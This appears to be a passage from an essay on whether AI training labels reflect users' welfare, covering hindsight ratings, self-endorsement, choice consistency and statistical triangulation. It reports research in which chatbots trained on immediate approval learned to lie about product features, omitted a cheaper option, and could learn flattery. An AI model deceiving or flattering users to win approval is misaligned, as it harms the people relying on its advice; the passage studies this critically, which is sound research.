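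One reason for doubt is that a brand name may itself help relieve a headache. In a British trial published in 1981, Branthwaite and Cooper gave women with headaches tablets in branded or plain packets and found that branding increased relief. A shopper who believes in the brand might therefore get more relief from it than a pharmacist would. If so, the pharmacist's choice could be wrong for the shopper even though it is right for the pharmacist. An economist could answer that the shopper would lose this benefit if she learned the facts, and would then be better off saving her money. That is true once she is informed, but it doesn't show that her original purchase left her worse off.

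The comparison is also between groups, so a developer can't use it to identify which of the 26 purchases were mistakes, and some pharmacists bought the national brand too. Showing a particular shopper the ingredients and seeing what she did next would be a more convincing way to correct her label.

In Sobel's everyday example of this practice, visitors ask locals about restaurants, choosing people likely to be "relevantly similar to us". A visitor who hates spicy food learns little from a local who loves it, however many restaurants the local has tried. Bernheim gives another reason for caution. He defends deference to people's own judgments partly because only they have direct access to their experiences, while others can only make educated guesses. An editor knows far more than Ana about what agents want, so if the editor marks the critical reply as better, this is good evidence about how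 to get the book published. It is weaker evidence about how much Ana would mind giving up her evenings to revise it.

### Rating a chatbot after the outcome

With hindsight, users have more information and still make the judgment themselves. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, after first explaining why training a chatbot on immediate ratings can teach it to mislead.

A shopper who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how her purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Suppose no television in the shop has the 8K resolution she needs. If the chatbot falsely says that one does and she believes it, she buys it and expects a "true utility" score of 1. If it tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. Her immediate ratings therefore favor the lie. Once she knows the outcomes, her ratings favor the truth, because the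 purchase scores −1 and buying nothing still scores 0.

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of people's decisions, because waiting for real people to suffer them would be slow and sometimes unethical. After the shopper talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the result in a separate step, without taking the chatbot's claims as input. The rater sees that result before judging. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it cannot earn a better rating by persuading anyone that the television has a feature it lacks.

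Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even when the simulator makes errors, because the errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. This is mostly right, but a chatbot could still raise its score by steering shoppers toward a product the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly gave an unsuitable set a 60 percent chance of having 8K, buying it would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 on average, which is better than buying nothing. Training would then reward whatever the chatbot said to sell that set, including a lie. In practice, a weaker simulator did only slightly worse. With one of the training methods, the average score was 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, 0.12 when a much smaller one did, and −0.71 when the raters gave immediate feedback.

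These scores came from simulated shoppers, and a language model also supplied the ratings used in training. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). The shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, although its customers were much worse off than if they had bought nothing.

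### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in the United States, recruited through the website Prolific. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of ten shopping scenarios, ten for each chatbot. Participants saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price, and the chatbot answered with replies it had generated earlier. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

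| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| "True utility" (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots. After learning the outcome, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings lowered their ratings by more than a point, while ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot hardly changed. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to get better outcomes, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot.

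The training also seems to have made the chatbot more truthful outside shopping conversations, the only kind Liang and colleagues had trained it on. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information was 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings. This is evidence that hindsight discourages lying.

The study gives much less evidence about whether hindsight labels match people's interests, because the researchers' formula for "true utility" measures success at a goal they had assigned. Before giving their second rating, buyers learned whether the product met that same goal, so it was to be expected that the second ratings would follow the formula more closely than the first. Participants were never going to watch the television, so they had no reason to discover that they didn't care about 8K.

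The formula also depends on someone's judgment of how bad different outcomes are. Any unsuitable purchase scores −1, whether it costs $1,000 or $1,800. A chatbot that leads half its customers to the ideal purchase and half to an unsuitable one averages 0, the same as a chatbot that persuades everyone to buy nothing. Many shoppers would prefer the first chatbot if returning a product were easy. The gap between −0.16 and 0.43 is probably too large for a modest change in the scoring to reverse. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people value the same outcome differently, and they suggest tailoring the simulated outcomes to each user.

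### What hindsight leaves out

A rater who learns how her own purchase turned out may still not know what she missed. In one of the simulated conversations, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot, trained with hindsight about purchased items only, mentioned just the $950 model and called it the only one that met the requirement. The shopper bought it and found that the racks did adjust. Her purchase scored 770/950, or about 0.81, but she saw nothing afterwards that would have let her know she had overpaid.

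The study with people had a similar gap, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing more. If a chatbot had talked someone out of buying a suitable product, that person's second rating could not have reflected the mistake. Liang and colleagues also tried showing simulated raters the full facts about every option. This solves the problem for a choice between dishwashers, but for most advice nobody knows how the other options would have turned out.

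People also judge a decision by its result even when the result was due to luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a doctor who decides to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. Participants rated the decision as better when told that the patient survived than when told that he died, though the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Good advice may therefore be labeled bad in hindsight because of one patient's outcome.

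Averaging over many simulated outcomes would reduce this problem, but it can create another if raters only mark which reply was better. Suppose the operation brings a small benefit to the 92 percent who survive. If every rater prefers the reply with the better outcome, the reply recommending surgery wins 92 percent of comparisons against one recommending painkillers. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the surgery reply about 2.4 points higher. The gap would be the same whether the operation added ten healthy years or cured a mild ache, because the labels record how often surgery turned out better, not by how much. To make that difference count, a developer would have to ask raters how good or bad each outcome was, and then decide how to weigh a death against many small benefits.

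### Later evidence about real advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75 percent of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, they reported no greater well-being than people who had chatted with it about less personal matters. A developer who took people's willingness to follow the advice as a sign that it benefited them would have been too optimistic. The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad, since a better career decision may take more than a few weeks to make someone happier.

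*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the shopping study. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Approval was lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on advice that conflicted with their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. But users who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably.

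These comparisons involve different conversations, and only some users leave ratings, so they can't show how one person's view changes over time. But they support Liang and colleagues' claim that immediate approval can reward harmful replies. They also suggest that consequences correct a rating only when the user recognizes them. The shopper in the study learned from the researchers that her television lacked 8K. Someone who believes her family is plotting against her may interpret every later event as confirmation.

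### Getting used to a bad outcome

People can also give conflicting verdicts on an outcome they know well. A colostomy reroutes the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Role of Decision and Experience Utility in Public Policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses findings that people with colostomies report being about as happy as other people, yet also say they would give up part of their remaining lives to have normal bowels again.

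Ignorance can't easily explain this, because the patients have lived both with and without a colostomy and so are better informed than almost any rater a developer could hire. The operation seems to have done them little harm if we ask how happy they are, but a lot if we ask what they would sacrifice to reverse it. They may be rating their happiness by a lower standard than before, or they may have adapted so well that they now overestimate the benefit of a reversal. They may also value a working body for reasons that have little to do with happiness.

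People whose colostomies have been reversed come closest to the judge Mill described, because they have experienced life with a colostomy and life after it. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) found that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, as the title suggests, or current patients may be making the best of things. Asking someone who has lived through both doesn't resolve the disagreement, because she can only answer after the reversal.

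A hedonist would probably trust the reports of happiness, provided that patients used the scale as other people do. A preference theorist would give more weight to what patients would sacrifice. An objective theorist might count the loss of a bodily function as bad even for a patient who no longer minded it. All three could accept the same survey results and still disagree about whether a hindsight label of "harmless" was correct for the operation.

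### Ana a year later

Ana's case adds a further difficulty, because the reply she follows changes what she wants. Liang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed. They describe the value of an outcome as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the values of successive moments under those preferences and γ discounts later ones. They prove that a rater who sees only the first N steps after a conversation misses at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the difference in value between the best and worst possible moments. If γ is 0.9, that is about 3.1 times the difference after 10 steps and less than 0.05 times after 50. If preferences are fixed, a rater who waits long enough therefore sees nearly everything that matters. Ana's preferences change during the wait, so a later label may reflect her new preferences as well as how things turned out.

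The sum also treats a life as a collection of separate moments. *Well-Being and Time* argues that the value of a period depends on its overall shape, so a life that starts badly and improves can differ in value from one with the same good and bad moments in a different order. Suppose three years are worth 1, 2 and 3 to Ana. With γ at 0.9 they add up to 5.23, while the same years in reverse add up to 5.61. Someone who cares about how a life develops might still prefer the years that get better. When the label is given matters for the same reason. Ana might call the encouraging reply a disaster after six months of refusals, but after three years she might see those months as the beginning of her writing life.

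Even if everyone agreed on when to ask Ana, the developer would have two possible Anas to ask, each glad of the reply she followed. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that a life should be judged by how the person feels about it while she is leading it, not by how she would have felt about it had she never led it. On that view, the developer should ignore what each Ana thinks of the other's life and compare how strongly each favors her own. This sensibly keeps either Ana from judging a life she doesn't understand. But if both rate their year 8 out of 10, the developer needs to know whether an 8 means the same to a woman who has learned to be content with small successes as to one who has learned to notice every fault.

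Only one of these Anas will exist, so the developer would have to simulate the other. A simulator trained on thousands of memoirs by writers and editors might describe both years convincingly, and each simulated Ana might give the reply she received the highest rating. More simulations would make the two ratings more precise, but the developer would still have to decide whether Ana's contentment at the press was a benefit of the critical reply or only showed that she had got used to the outcome.

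## The person's own endorsement and consistency as tests of a label

Experts and future selves may know more than Ana does, but the label is supposed to be about her. A developer could therefore ask Ana which of her judgments she stands by. Ferreira proposes a criterion of this kind, which counts a choice as evidence of welfare only if the person would want to repeat it.

### An apple and a chocolate bar

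Ferreira gives the example of Norah, who chooses an apple to eat in a week's time but takes a Snickers bar when she can choose again on the day. The example comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which 62 to 82 percent of the people who had picked a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one on the day, depending on how hungry they were at each choice.

An analyst who trusts only choices that stay the same in every context would leave the snacks unranked, as the unambiguous choice relation does when nobody has set any choices aside. An analyst who trusts only choices made after reasoning would probably record the apple as better, on the grounds that food within reach makes people impulsive. Ferreira trusts only confirmed choices, meaning those that the person, at the time of the evaluation, would want herself to repeat. If Norah later says she would want to take the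 Snickers on both occasions, an analyst following Ferreira records the Snickers as better.

The question is what Norah would want herself to choose, which may differ from what she expects to choose. In a survey that Ferreira cites, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked 929 people both questions about imaginary decisions, such as whether to take a job that pays less but allows more sleep. The two answers differed 28 percent of the time.

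A person can also consistently make a choice that she does not endorse. If Norah smokes at every opportunity but says she would like to quit, an analyst who looks for stable choices records smoking as better for her. Ferreira's criterion leaves smoking and not smoking unranked, because her choices conflict with what she says she wants.

### The case for asking

Ferreira argues that confirmed choices keep up with people's changing preferences. Suppose Norah ordered pork chops for years and now orders the vegetable roast because she objects to animal suffering. Her old orders conflict with her new ones, so an analyst who looks for stable choices can't rank the dishes. Asking Norah would settle which dish she prefers. Careful reasoning doesn't prevent such changes, since someone can think hard about travel insurance, buy the standard policy and later wish she had bought the premium one.

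Choices alone may also fail to reveal some parts of well-being. When researchers asked Americans to trade off more than 100 aspects of well-being, being a good person who lives by their own values ranked fourth. Norah's answers may show whether her choices live up to her values. Finally, Ferreira argues that respecting a person means respecting the choices she wants others to respect, which may not be all the choices she makes.

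The argument from respect is persuasive as a reason to defer to Norah, but it doesn't give the analyst a reason to think she is right. The strength of the other arguments depends largely on Ferreira's definition of welfare as what is good for people "as actually judged by themselves". If welfare is whatever Norah judges good for her when the analyst asks, it is hard to find a better test than asking her. A hedonist would instead want to know how she felt after eating each snack. Ferreira excludes theories based on pleasure and pain from the comparison and calls confirmed choices a fallible guide.

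Even on this definition, an answer may soon be out of date. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah loved a theater matinee last Wednesday, but she spent last night drinking and says she wouldn't want to go today. A friend making plans for this afternoon should listen to her, but a friend making plans for next Wednesday should probably ask again. A developer who trains a reward model is more like the second friend, because the model will keep scoring replies for months after the raters answer.

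### Who confirms the confirmation?

Ferreira admits that people may lie about tax avoidance, misunderstand unfamiliar medical decisions, answer strategically when they hope to influence policy, and be swayed by the wording of a question. To reduce these problems, an analyst can provide impartial advice, ask people to swear to tell the truth, present the question in several ways, and point out contradictions. The criterion then becomes whether the person would want to repeat the choice under these favorable conditions.

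But Ferreira acknowledges that favorable conditions are also a frame. Suppose Norah confirms the Snickers when the analyst asks before lunch and the apple when the analyst asks afterward. The analyst could declare that people think more clearly after lunch, but Ferreira's aim was to let Norah decide which choices to set aside. Asking Norah to choose between her two answers would produce a third answer, which could also depend on when the analyst asks.

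One might reply that a judgment about one's own desires has more authority than the desires themselves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such judgments in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug, also wants not to take it, and wants the second desire to determine what they do. The third desire is a second-order desire because it is about another desire. Since the addict sides with the desire not to take the drug, Frankfurt held that the craving moves them against their own will.

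Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still desires. Adding one to a conflict increases the number of competing desires but doesn't show which should prevail. If the addict's second-order desire has authority because a third-order desire supports it, the same question arises about the third-order desire. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary, because someone who can make such a commitment to a higher-order desire could just as well make it to a first-order one.

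Frankfurt and Watson were arguing about free action, but Watson's point also applies to welfare. Norah may want not to want chocolate because she has thought about her health, or because a relative once mocked her for eating it. Oliver (2024) adds in *On choice inconsistency* that smokers may say they wish to quit because they think the interviewer expects it, and may overlook what they enjoy about smoking when they answer.

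Watson held that what matters is what a person values, which can differ from what she most strongly desires at any level. That would explain why the relative's mockery should count for less than Norah's concern for her health. The analyst would also have to find out what Norah values, and Norah could be wrong about whether living by those values is good for her. Her answer is still useful when she remembers both snacks and knows how each made her feel, but it is then useful because of what she knows about the snacks.

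### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

An analyst can ask people to endorse a rule, rather than their choices, and then check whether their choices follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They used colored circles to explain six rules for choosing between gambles. Under one rule, someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. For each rule, participants either let the experimenters apply it for them or made the relevant choice themselves. Participants could win up to $30, so anyone who thought a rule would sometimes give her the worse gamble had reason to refuse it.

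Participants accepted the six rules about 85 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would make a person switch when an option disappeared, and participants accepted these about 10 percent of the time. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, including many that had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had refused it broke it 24 percent of the time. This difference could have arisen by chance.

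Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. In one example, a participant chose among a 20 percent chance of $10 (black), a 40 percent chance of $6 (gray) and a 20 percent chance of $7 (white). With all three on offer she picked black, but without white she picked gray. White is worse than black, so its presence seems irrelevant to the choice between black and gray. She could change either choice, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

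The table shows what people did, as a percentage of the conflicts. It includes a later online study of 500 people, which tested only the independence rule, the one that the usual choices in the Allais paradox break. Under this rule, mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which of the two a person prefers.

| Rule that people had accepted and broken | Left the conflict | Gave up the rule | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Other changes |
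|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, laboratory | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Its opposite, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the choices people changed to fit a rule were mistakes by their own standards, because people had more information when they revised than when they first chose. The laboratory results support this, since people were much more willing to change their gambles to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite. The online results don't support it, because people who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their gambles to fit it just as often as people who had accepted independence changed theirs to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants answered more carelessly, but if careless people can pass the test by obeying a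 bad rule, passing it is weak evidence of what they want.

Other results suggest that some participants deferred to the rule. Among online participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking, 36 percent changed their gambles to fit independence and 17 percent gave up independence. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people changed their gambles significantly more often to follow the sensible rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, the rule about disappearing options and the rule against circular preferences. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the result for disappearing options, but the effect was smaller. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of that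 rule and 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. Just over half of the participants had accepted the opposite rule.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why some rules failed their test. People may reject independence when they see what it requires, or they may find mixtures of gambles so confusing that they don't recognize a violation even after an explanation. A person who leaves a conflict unresolved may therefore be standing by her choices or may not have understood the problem.

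### Reconsidering a retirement plan

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical investment choices that determined how much they could spend each year in retirement. They presented the same choice in different ways instead of asking the students to accept abstract rules.

In one version of a choice, both plans carry a 50 percent chance of leading to a gamble that pays $108,000 or $52,000 with equal probability. Otherwise, the safer plan pays $150,000, while the riskier plan pays $225,000 or $108,000 with equal probability. In the other version, students see only the final probabilities. The safer plan offers a 50 percent chance of $150,000 and a 25 percent chance each of $108,000 and $52,000. The riskier plan offers a 50 percent chance of $108,000 and a 25 percent chance each of $225,000 and $52,000. Among the 237 students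 who took part in two sessions, 26.1 percent of initial choices differed between versions like these.

Benjamin and colleagues showed students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same plan or different ones. Students could then change either choice, both or neither. For comparison, the students also saw some pairs that already agreed. Students who attended both sessions made changes in 46.0 percent of the conflicting pairs but only 1.9 percent of the agreeing ones. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, conflicts between versions had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of possible cases, and circular preferences had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

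The low figure of 1.9 percent shows that students didn't change their answers at random. It is weaker evidence about whether they felt pressure to be consistent, because nobody had pointed to a conflict in those pairs. Better evidence comes from students repeatedly breaking the rule that a choice between two investments shouldn't depend on whether the person can see what might have happened earlier but didn't. These conflicts did not become rarer with reconsideration, although students who only wanted to look consistent could have removed them as easily as the others. Perhaps the students cared about what might have been, in which case it was part of their options and not a frame.

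Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what the students would prefer if they deliberated fully and made no errors in reasoning. They admit that better conditions might not bring people's choices steadily closer to that ideal, but they find the lack of reversals reassuring. The steady improvement, however, was in the agreement among the students' choices, which could have increased whether or not the choices suited them.

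### How the design affects the verdict

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the opposite rules in the Ohio experiment had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They left out the opposite rules, called the remaining rules "choice assistants", let everyone review all their choices, and used gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules.

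One of their gambles offers a 20 percent chance of €30 and a 42 percent chance of €9. Another offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38 percent chance of €9, so it looks worse for anyone who prefers more money to less. But a single random number determines the result of both, and one time in five the first gamble pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who wants to avoid that disappointment may prefer the second gamble even if they fully understand the odds.

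Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up changing her gambles and accepting the rule, and intentional if she kept her gambles and refused the rule. Of the violations that fit either description, about 30 percent were mistakes and the rest were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one that forbids choosing a gamble with worse odds, as in the example.

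In the Ohio experiment, by contrast, people changed their choice of gambles in about four in five of the conflicts they resolved. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different gambles and only the Ohio experiment restricted revisions to people who had accepted a rule. Still, the difference suggests that what people say on reflection depends on how the experimenter sets it up. Ferreira faced the same difficulty with Norah's answers before and after lunch.

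### Which choice was the mistake?

Suppose these experiments had no design flaws and the participant who chose between the black and gray gambles wanted to obey the rule. She could pick black both times or gray both times. If gray is better for her, one of her original choices was right, and changing the other would make both right. But if she changes the right one instead, her choices will be consistent and both wrong. The 47 percent figure for changed gambles includes revisions in either direction, so it can't show how often people moved toward the better gamble.

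The revision shows that she was willing to give up one of her choices when she saw them together, and an analyst who cares about her considered opinion should note that. But it is evidence of her interests only if there is some reason to think she changed the right choice. She might say, for instance, that the white gamble had made black look like a bargain and that she had barely looked at gray. This would be evidence that she had misunderstood her options, and it would count against her choice of black even if she had never heard of the rule.

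A developer who asks raters to revise their picks until none conflict will get data that a reward model can fit more closely. If the raters tend to resolve conflicts by favoring the more flattering reply, the model will also learn to flatter more reliably.

### Whether an inconsistency has to contain a mistake

Oliver denies that inconsistent choices must involve a mistake. A host might offer a guest one chocolate biscuit and one plain one. The guest likes chocolate but takes the plain biscuit to be polite. If the host had offered two chocolate biscuits and a plain one, the guest would have taken a chocolate one. An economist who recorded only the type of biscuit would say that adding an option had reversed the guest's preference, yet the guest has good reasons for both choices.

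Oliver also points to people who stand by their inconsistencies. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people tended to choose a likely but modest prize over a small chance of a large one, then put a higher price on the small chance. When Lichtenstein explained the conflict to respondents, most did not want to change their answers. Oliver infers from the consistent direction of these reversals that people intend them. That doesn't follow, since optical illusions also mislead people in a consistent direction. Oliver also suggests that people focus on the size of the prize when they set a price, which could explain the pattern even if no one intends it.

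Beck gives inconsistency more weight. Beck's account of purified preferences adjusts a person's attitudes as little as possible until they fit together. On this account, attitudes can conflict even when the person has a good reason for each. Beck imagines a billionaire who offers someone enough money to save humanity if she believes one claim, believes that it implies a second, and believes that the second is false. She has an excellent reason to hold all three beliefs, but they are still inconsistent.

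Beck also explains that if A is better for a person than B, and B is better for her than C, then C can't be better for her than A. So if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong about what is better for her. A consistency test can therefore show that there is an error without any theory of interests, though it can't show which preference is wrong.

Taking the last chocolate biscuit is a different act from taking one of two, so the polite guest is not a counterexample to Beck. Oliver accepts that some inconsistencies are plain errors, as when a British shop orders shoes without realizing that the manufacturer uses American sizes. They disagree largely about how often a change of context changes what the person is choosing. Checking for consistency can't resolve this disagreement, because an analyst has to decide whether two choices concern the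 same options before saying that they conflict.

Beck would use common beliefs about a good life only to break ties between equally small changes to a person's attitudes, not to overrule someone who prefers cake and whose attitudes are already consistent. He accepts the strange consequence that eating another slice could change the corrected label for someone torn between health and cake. If her taste for cake grows stronger, her attitudes may become consistent in favor of cake, and the label would then change from fruit to cake.

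Ana's attitudes could clash in the same way. Suppose she intends to publish her novel, believes she needs harsh criticism to do so, and still prefers the encouraging reply. She could resolve the clash by coming to prefer the critical reply, or by giving up on publishing and writing for pleasure. Most people think it is good both to finish what one has started and to enjoy one's evenings, so common beliefs don't settle which she should choose. If the developer asked Ana to choose, she would have to decide how much publication matters to her, and her attitudes would be consistent whichever way she decided.

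## What agreement among several imperfect criteria can prove

No criterion discussed so far can certify a label for Ana's two replies by itself, but several together might do better. Suppose that Ana prefers the critical reply once she knows the facts about agents, is glad a year later that she followed it, and stands by it whenever the developer asks. Each result could be misleading, because the facts may have dampened her mood, she might have been just as glad of the encouraging reply, and her endorsement may depend on when she gives it. Still, it would be a coincidence if all three misled in the same direction. A developer who infers from their agreement that the label is right is relying on triangulation.

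### Why agreement counts as evidence

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, by the philosopher Wimsatt (1981), defends this kind of inference for science in general. Wimsatt calls a result robust if people reach it in several independent ways. We believe that a table is really there partly because the edges we see coincide with the edges we feel, and few illusions could affect both senses so consistently. He quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" are simplified models whose conclusions Levins compared.

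Several short arguments can support a conclusion more reliably than one long argument. If an argument has ten steps and each is 95 percent reliable, the chance that every step is sound is only about 60 percent. But if three independent arguments each fail 20 percent of the time, the chance that all three fail is less than 1 percent.

The criteria for welfare labels seem to fail in different ways. Bad luck with agents could distort a label Ana gives in hindsight, but not one she gave before sending the book out. A wish to look consistent could distort her endorsement, but it doesn't affect what she knows about publishing.

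Agreement is more convincing when it is specific to the quality in question. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed checking this by measuring several traits with several methods each. Two methods of measuring honesty should give similar results, and those results should agree more closely than measures of honesty and courtesy taken with the same method. Otherwise, the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

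Campbell and Fiske applied this check to a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and took a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits, such as courtesy and honesty, correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. An analyst who had only the ratings would have seen strong agreement, most of which came from using a single method.

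### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can use agreement among criteria to estimate how accurate each one is, even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records. A review by Walter and Irwig (1988), *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describes how Dawid and Skene applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. The analyst starts with a guess about each patient's true condition, such as the majority rating, and uses it to estimate how often each anaesthetist errs. The analyst then uses those error rates to improve the guesses about the patients, uses the improved guesses to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

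The method avoids the circularity between mistakes and true preferences by assuming that the raters' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among equally fit patients, one anaesthetist's error must not make another's more likely.

A simple case shows how much follows from this assumption. Suppose a developer has many pairs of replies, one critical and one encouraging, and applies three criteria to each pair. Criterion 1 is the user's informed judgment, criterion 2 is hindsight and criterion 3 is the user's endorsement. A label is +1 if it favors the critical reply and −1 if it favors the encouraging one, and the true answer is coded the same way. Assume that +1 and −1 are equally common among the true answers, and that each criterion is as accurate when the true answer is +1 as when it is −1.

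For each criterion, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect criterion and 0 for a coin toss. If the errors are independent given the truth, the correlation between the labels from criteria 1 and 2 is r₁₂ = a₁a₂. For example, if informed judgment is right 80 percent of the time and hindsight 75 percent, both are right in 60 percent of cases and both are wrong in 5 percent, so they agree in 65 percent and disagree in 35 percent. With this coding, the correlation is the difference between those two shares, 0.30, which equals 0.6 × 0.5.

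The developer can observe the correlations but not the accuracies. With three criteria, however, the unknown values of a₂ and a₃ cancel out:

a₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃

If endorsement is right 70 percent of the time, the three correlations are r₁₂ = 0.30, r₁₃ = 0.24 and r₂₃ = 0.20. The formula gives a₁² = 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36, so a₁ is 0.6. The developer can therefore correctly infer that informed judgment is 80 percent accurate without having any correct answers to check it against.

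But a₁ could be −0.6, because squaring removes the sign. Informed judgment would then be right only 20 percent of the time, hindsight 25 percent and endorsement 30 percent. All three would do worse than chance, yet the correlations would be the same. The labels alone can't rule this out, and it is not an absurd possibility for welfare labels. In the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for harm.

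Medical researchers can usually dismiss the mirror-image solution. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. They used results from the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 percent of the school group and 71.7 percent of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. The mirror-image solution puts the disease in 97.3 percent of the school group and 28.3 percent of the sanatorium group, with both tests nearly always wrong. Researchers can reject it because sanatoriums treated tuberculosis patients, so the disease should be more common there than in a school district.

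Hui and Walter could also compare their estimates with an outside standard. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by growing the bacteria, the two tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent, close to the estimates.

Even this success has a limit, because both tests rely on a skin reaction to proteins from the bacterium, and people who carry the bacterium without being ill can react too. If both tests detect infection rather than illness, the method will count healthy carriers as true cases. The comparison with confirmed patients could not have revealed this error, since all of those patients were ill.

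### Three criteria that track what sounds sensible

The criteria for welfare labels could have a similar problem. Suppose that informed judgment, hindsight and endorsement all depend on which reply sounds more sensible. Users may have grown up hearing that serious people welcome criticism, and may rely on this idea when they learn new facts, look back on a year or reconsider a choice. Suppose also that the more sensible-sounding reply is better for the user 60 percent of the time.

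The three criteria now identify the more sensible-sounding reply with 80, 75 and 70 percent accuracy, and their errors are independent given which reply that is. The labels are unchanged, so the correlations are still 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, and the formula still gives a₁ = 0.6.

The change is in how much the developer can infer when all three criteria agree. If they track the person's interests, the odds in favor of a label are 4 to 1 from informed judgment, 3 to 1 from hindsight and 7 to 3 from endorsement. Independence lets the developer multiply these odds to get 28 to 1, so the label is right with probability 28/29, or about 97 percent.

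If the criteria track what sounds sensible, 28/29 is only the probability that they have picked the more sensible-sounding reply. The label matches the person's interests if the criteria picked that reply and it was better for the person, or if they picked the other reply and that one was better. The probability of a match is 28/29 × 0.6 + 1/29 × 0.4, or about 59 percent. A hundred more criteria of the same kind could raise it to 60 percent at most.

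More generally, if the common factor matches the person's interests in a share m of cases, a unanimous label is right with probability (1 + 27m)/29. That is about 97 percent when m is 1, 50 percent when m is one half, and 3 percent when m is 0, which is the mirror-image solution. The correlations are the same for every value of m, so they can show that the criteria share a common factor but not that this factor is welfare.

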